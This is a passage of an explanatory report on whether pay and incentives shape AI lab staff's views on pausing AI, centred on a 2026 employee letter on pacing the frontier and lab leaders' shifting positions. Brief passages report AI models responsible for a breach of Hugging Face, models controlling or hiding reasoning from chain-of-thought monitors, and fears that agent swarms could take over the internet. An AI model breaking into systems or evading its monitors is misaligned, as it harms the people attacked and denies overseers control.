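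Donors' interests can also influence research without anyone faking a result. AI Impacts, which runs the large surveys of AI researchers, has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and from other backers of that movement who had supported campaigns about existential risk. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suspect that the movement influenced how AI Impacts framed the survey's questions. This is possible, because wording can change risk estimates considerably. A team with different funders could check by asking a similar sample differently worded questions.

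Donors who fund outside safety researchers may have ties to a lab. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a major donor to research on AI risk, led an early investment in Anthropic in 2021. He also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so a stake in a lab doesn't always stop a donor from backing one.

Such ties could soon matter more. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026). If much of that money goes to AI safety, many outside researchers could come to depend for funding on the success of a company whose chief executive opposes a pause. They might hesitate to campaign for one even if nobody asked them to hold back.

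The pledge doesn't remove the founders' incentive either. If a pause halved the share price, a founder who plans to give away 80% of $10 billion in shares would have $4 billion less to donate and $1 billion less to keep. Someone who cares about the charities might mind the first loss more. Generous employees could likewise come to see a high share price as a way of doing good.

Evaluators such as METR also need labs to give them access to unreleased models. A lab that disliked an evaluator's public statements could look for a friendlier evaluator, so evaluators have a reason to be tactful. Groups that campaign for a ban don't need this access, and their supporters may reward blunt language. Most of the incentives outsiders face favor taking the danger seriously, but some encourage calling for a pause and others discourage it.

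Many outside safety researchers could presumably earn far more at a lab, so those who refuse on principle are giving up money for their views. That is decent evidence that they are sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. A young researcher who hopes to join a lab eventually also has a reason not to attack one now.

### Do incentives change sincere beliefs?

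Experiments suggest that having a stake in a question can bias how people judge it. In a 1995 study, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of people to negotiate a lawsuit settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Both read the same case file and guessed how much a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs still guessed higher than the defendants. The gap shrank by more than half when people read the file before learning which side they would take.

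If the labs work in a similar way, pay should have biased safety staff less than engineers who first heard the arguments about AI risk as employees, because many safety staff knew those arguments before a lab offered them shares. That would fit the finding that safety staff and outside safety researchers give similar estimates of the risk. But a short negotiation experiment is a poor model of a career, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI lab employees.

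Highly paid people such as Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei warn of extinction, which is evidence against the crudest version of the theory, that equity simply makes people deny the danger. Samuel Marks's impression that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority also counts against this version, because the earliest recruits tend to hold the most valuable shares.

However, warnings can also be good for business. The State of AI, a website, argues that Anthropic has lost little by talking about existential risk, because doing so marks it out as the careful lab. The site makes an exception for the share prospectus, where a company is legally liable for what it tells investors about risks. That liability gives managers a reason to disclose dangers they might otherwise play down.

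The timing of Anthropic's proposals drew attention to its motives. The company, valued at $965 billion, confidentially filed to go public in June 2026, as Buntz reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). That same week, it argued that the world should keep the option to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy, noting that Anthropic had suffered real consequences for one of its safety positions that spring. Both views could be partly right. Keeping the option to pause costs shareholders little until someone uses it, so the proposal is weak evidence of what the company would do when a pause became expensive.

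Beliefs that could lower the share price are more useful than warnings about danger for judging whether pay influences what staff believe. Few current Anthropic employees say publicly that the company should stop training stronger models even if its rivals don't, but fear that a worse company would take the lead explains this about as well as equity does. The Anthropic capabilities employee who favored a worldwide moratorium lasting decades is better evidence that pay doesn't determine what people believe, since such a moratorium would probably have wiped out much of the value of the company's shares. But one example doesn't show how common such independence is.

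Anthropic's rapid growth might allow a fairer test. People hired for similar jobs a few months apart can hold share awards of very different value because the share price rose in between. If an anonymous survey found the richer group consistently less willing to support a pause, equity would be a likely cause. If both groups gave the same answers, it would be hard to argue that the extra millions had affected anyone's views.

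## Why did over a thousand lab employees back tools for slowing AI in 2026?

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for ways to slow AI down, and several of their bosses signed it too. Nine months earlier, only 15 current employees of the leading labs had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. The letter can help test the four explanations, although it asked for much less than a ban.

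### What the letter asks for

*Pacing the Frontier*, which the employees signed, argues that society may need "the option to buy time" because automated AI research could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the resulting systems. AI companies think they may be close to automating this research. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow all of them together.

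The letter makes one request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now, or the government to force one to. It sets no speed limit, danger sign or deadline, and it never mentions extinction. Someone could sign it while expecting that nobody would ever use the tools. Some news coverage missed the difference between developing these tools and slowing down. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) carried a CNN report that staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

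The signers don't list the tools they want. A technical tool might let inspectors check what a company's chips are doing. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, cites a finding by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that inspectors could reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if they had enough information. They could then rerun a sample of the work a company reported, and a mismatch would suggest that the company had used its chips for something else. A governance tool might be an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Two signers, one at Google and one at OpenAI, named antitrust law as an obstacle.

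### Who signed

On the first evening the list had 1,134 names, according to the copy that akrolsmir saved. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 mostly worked at smaller companies. Later that evening Andrew Trask compared slightly higher counts with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduced the results:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
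|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are approximate, partly because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date. The Google signers also include people outside DeepMind, such as a security chief at Google Cloud, so DeepMind's true share is probably lower. Mowshowitz found xAI's absence from the list conspicuous.

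Senior staff were much more likely to sign than the average employee. The signers included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief AI scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Altman and Hassabis were not among the named signers, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

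Most signers gave no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff", so the number who worked on capabilities is unknown. Roughly 30 of the titles on the early list mention safety or alignment. At least 17 mention a stage of training, such as pretraining or reinforcement learning. Recruiters, sales staff and a labor economist also signed.

The letter therefore provides some of the missing evidence about capabilities staff. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, commented that models were doing more of the team's work every month and that it seemed "prudent to have the ability to slow down deliberately". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. These comments show that fear of rapid progress isn't confined to safety teams, though they don't show what the typical pretraining engineer thinks.

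The 70 public comments on the early list also show that the signers didn't have to agree on much. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called deliberate pacing a potentially extreme measure that "we may never need". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one.

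### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about 2026:

| Explanation | What should have happened |
|---|---|
| Selection | Little change within a few months, because the staff were mostly the same people |
| Social influence | A rush of support once respected leaders had signed |
| Incentives | Support for measures that also bind rivals and that the employer approves of |
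| Reasoned disagreement | A change of position after new capabilities and safety incidents |

A single event can fit more than one of them.

### Did the staff change, or their views?

Hiring changes a company's overall opinion slowly. If 10 percent of a lab's employees favored slowing down in April, the lab grew by a fifth by July, and 30 percent of the recruits favored it, support would have risen only to about 13 percent. If employees' views did swing between spring and summer, hiring can't have been the main cause.

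Nobody surveyed lab employees in the spring, so it isn't clear that they changed their minds. The 2026 letter's milder request could entirely explain the jump from 15 signatures to more than 1,100. In 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind declined to call for a ban, arguing that a ban was politically unrealistic and that calling for one would reduce safety researchers' influence inside the company. Nanda signed the 2026 letter, commenting that having the option to change pace was "obviously good". Neither objection applies to a modest request that lab executives had also signed, so Nanda could have signed without changing position.

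Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. This could be because people worried about AI had been choosing to work at Anthropic for years. However, Anthropic's chief executive signed and OpenAI's apparently didn't, so Anthropic would also have had the higher rate if employees were following their leaders.

Some signers soon left. Coxon resigned six weeks later, and Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's head of mission alignment, had left by the time the company announced a partial pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists three other recent departures from OpenAI's ethics and safety teams but doesn't give reasons. If worried people continue to leave, support inside the labs for slowing down could fall even as the danger grows.

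### Did employees follow their leaders?

The list had 1,134 names on the first evening and 1,324 by August 2, five days later, according to Willison (2026). About 86 percent of those people had therefore signed by the end of the first day. This is evidence against the idea that the leaders' signatures set off a public cascade, since most employees would then have signed after the letter came out.

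The rush to sign could have happened earlier, while organizers were collecting names in private. Someone who heard that Pachocki or Amodei had signed would have had good reason to think signing was safe. The published list puts prominent people first, so it doesn't show the order in which people signed.

Some signers hoped to influence others. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at every lab, in both the United States and China, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Players in a stag hunt are likewise expected to cooperate once they see that the others are ready.

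Executives' endorsements in September looked more like a cascade. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours after Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed. Evidence about AI can't have changed much in nine hours, so it doesn't explain why they all spoke that day. The executives may have already held this view and been waiting for a rival to go first, or they may have coordinated privately.

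### Did new evidence change their minds?

The letter followed several months of surprises. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, some of which had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. In June Anthropic reported that Claude was writing most of its code. On July 21, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face had caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

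The breach probably didn't cause the letter on its own. A week is a short time to agree on wording with several rival companies and collect more than 1,100 names, so the organizers had probably started before the disclosure. Only one of the 70 early comments mentions Hugging Face, while many more are about the speed of progress. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, mostly at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote code by hand a year earlier, but now instructs Claude and lets it run the experiments.

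The case that people changed their minds through reasoning is stronger for the companies' leaders, whose positions kept changing after July. In its endorsement, OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". In August it paused some of its work and slowed the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own safety rules, and Altman suggested that the model also showed signs of misalignment.

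The pause was short and partial. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published a few days later, called the model significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. If OpenAI did solve the problem before the release, the conditional pause worked as it should. But OpenAI was rewriting the safety rules at the same time, so outsiders had trouble telling whether the model had met the standard or the standard had changed.

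Pachocki's essay gives technical reasons for going slower. OpenAI had relied on reading its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working on a problem. This was becoming less reliable because the reasoning was increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, models had become better at controlling it, and they could do more without writing anything down. Pachocki concluded that no lab understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs shared safety standards.

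Yet OpenAI was directing its research toward self-improving AI, because Pachocki saw no other way to remain at the frontier. The essay says this doesn't mean that greatly accelerating the research is right for the whole field. It also offers a reason to continue: people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. Pachocki's position shows that someone can sincerely want AI development to slow while helping to advance it.

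In his September essay, Amodei also said he had changed his mind, citing the sharp acceleration in AI since the summer and the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He added that researchers could learn a great deal about alignment from current models, unlike those of 2023.

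That is a coherent reason to oppose a pause in 2023 and support pacing in 2026. But only weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. OpenAI's pause, Pachocki's essay and Coxon's resignation all came between that report and Amodei's essay. It's unclear from the timing whether Amodei was responding to the evidence, a rival's example or an embarrassing week.

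The effect of the summer's events is easier to judge in outsiders, who saw them without working for a lab. Before the breach, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought it premature to force labs to slow down for its own sake. Afterward, Mowshowitz thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe alignment problems, and that other labs should check whether they needed to do the same. This is only one person, but it suggests that the events were enough to change the views of someone without lab shares or a lab manager to please.

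### Did the letter cost anyone anything?

The letter closely fits the incentive explanation. The tools it requests would also apply to rivals, and management at two of the largest labs approved of it. Signing carried much less risk of dismissal than calling for a shutdown would have. About a quarter of the early signers still withheld their names, so some evidently saw a risk, although it may have been harassment or the reaction of future employers rather than dismissal.

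However, someone who cared only about safety might have signed the same letter because they feared a less careful rival. Telling the explanations apart would require seeing employees support something that their employer disliked or that put their company at a disadvantage.

A few of the more than one thousand employees went further than their companies in signed comments. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

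OpenAI's August pause is harder to explain with a simple theory of incentives, because it delayed a valuable product while the company was preparing for an expected share listing. But Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the pause. Employees' concerns can therefore give companies a financial reason for caution, at least while those companies still depend on their staff.

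### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics said companies want governments to slow AI down for the companies' own benefit. Amodei's November essay proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to a December 2026 Axios story. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests, for instance by demanding safety tests that only large companies can afford.

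Amodei's essay contains a partial reply, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and agrees with. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed in most areas, and he thinks companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These are meaningful concessions, because an industry trying to protect itself would more likely ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits.

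A speed limit could still give the leading company an advantage. If a rival is three months behind and the law makes everyone progress at half speed, the rival will need six months to reach the leader's current position. The leader's product will stay the best on the market for twice as long. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Such a rule can still protect the public even if it also protects the market leader.

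In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doesn't object to restraint and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its share listing when Amodei called for a slowdown, which Karpf's argument treats as a reason to let someone outside the industry set the pace. Amodei partly accepts this, since the outside evaluators and legislation he proposes would take some control away from the labs.

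Others suspected that the warnings were meant to generate publicity. When Anthropic warned about self-improving AI in June, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train", Scientific American reported. But Carlsmith, Gao and others who signed the July letter had voiced similar fears long before Anthropic's listing, so the listing can't be the source of those fears, though it could have affected when the company chose to amplify them.

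The most specific accusation came from Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who said technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios. Pachocki's essay, by contrast, suggests using outside auditors to enforce safety standards. OpenAI told Axios it was working on safeguards no government yet required, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, but that doesn't address the criticism about audits. A company's lobbying is better evidence of its position than its scientists' writing, because successful lobbying has consequences for the company.

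### How outside researchers received it

Most outsiders who commented welcomed the letter but thought it asked for too little. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo raised his estimates of how likely the world was to handle AI cautiously. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network read the letter as almost "a call for help", but after talking to many signers, he said that "they don't want a pause".

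Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, using a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing. He said pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone knows how to turn it off.

Nate Soares reviewed the statement clause by clause. He called it "progress" and welcomed its request for help and its admission that society might need to buy time, but he thought it played down the danger. He compared its opening, which says that a better future is "not guaranteed", to engineers advertising better commutes over a bridge that experts thought might well collapse. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because it could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. He wrote that the statement should have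 said that society may need "the option to stop" before automated research gets out of control.

Mowshowitz agreed that this sentence would have been better, but thought many of the signers would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop". Both could be right, since a vague letter shows that many people are worried, while a blunt one with fewer names would have shown more clearly what worried them.

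Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, pointed out that the letter has no details about what form a slowdown would take and no conclusive evidence to show lawmakers that they need one. He suggested starting with better government monitoring and stricter enforcement of chip export controls. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, however, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for the claim that AI research is rapidly becoming automated.

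One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the letter would work. The reader argued that employees' letters succeed when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, but that this one was trying to change the policy of a government that didn't want to share control of an important technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to confirm this in September, when he said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't. The signers would answer that the tools are meant for this problem, since nobody can agree to slow down with a rival without a way to check that the rival is slowing down too.

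### How far apart are they now?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The main proposals of 2026 would have quite different effects on the labs:

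| Proposal | What should happen now | Would labs keep training stronger models? |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Governments start developing tools for a slowdown | Yes |
| Pachocki | Labs slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards | Yes, but not at full speed for much longer |
| Amodei | The law requires outside evaluators and sets speed limits | Yes, with required waits |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The government pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence | No |
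| Soares | Every lab stops | No |

The two sides come closest to agreeing on self-improving AI. Under Amodei's November outline, a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A 90-day wait would slow progress by about a fifth if new generations otherwise arrived once a year, but by 90 percent if AI-driven research could produce one every ten days. However fast the research became, a lab could build no more than about four such generations a year. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on self-improving AI was a priority for the next Congress. Either a strict waiting period or a narrow ban would stop the runaway process that the July signers fear most.

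Lab leaders have therefore moved much closer to the outside researchers' position. In 2023, none of the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind was a prominent signer of a letter asking for a six-month delay. By late 2026, Amodei was asking Congress for compulsory delays. It is less clear that ordinary employees have moved as far, because only about 4 percent of staff at the three labs with the most signers signed even July's mild request.

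They still disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence and who bears the burden of proof on safety. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely if they take enough care, and thinks a slowdown of a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Soares expects more time to help only if labs use it to stay away from superintelligence, because he doesn't think security measures and oversight could contain it. A ban like the one proposed in 2025 would remain in force if scientists still couldn't agree in 2030 on whether superintelligence would be controllable. Under Amodei's outline, labs would move more slowly but continue training stronger models.
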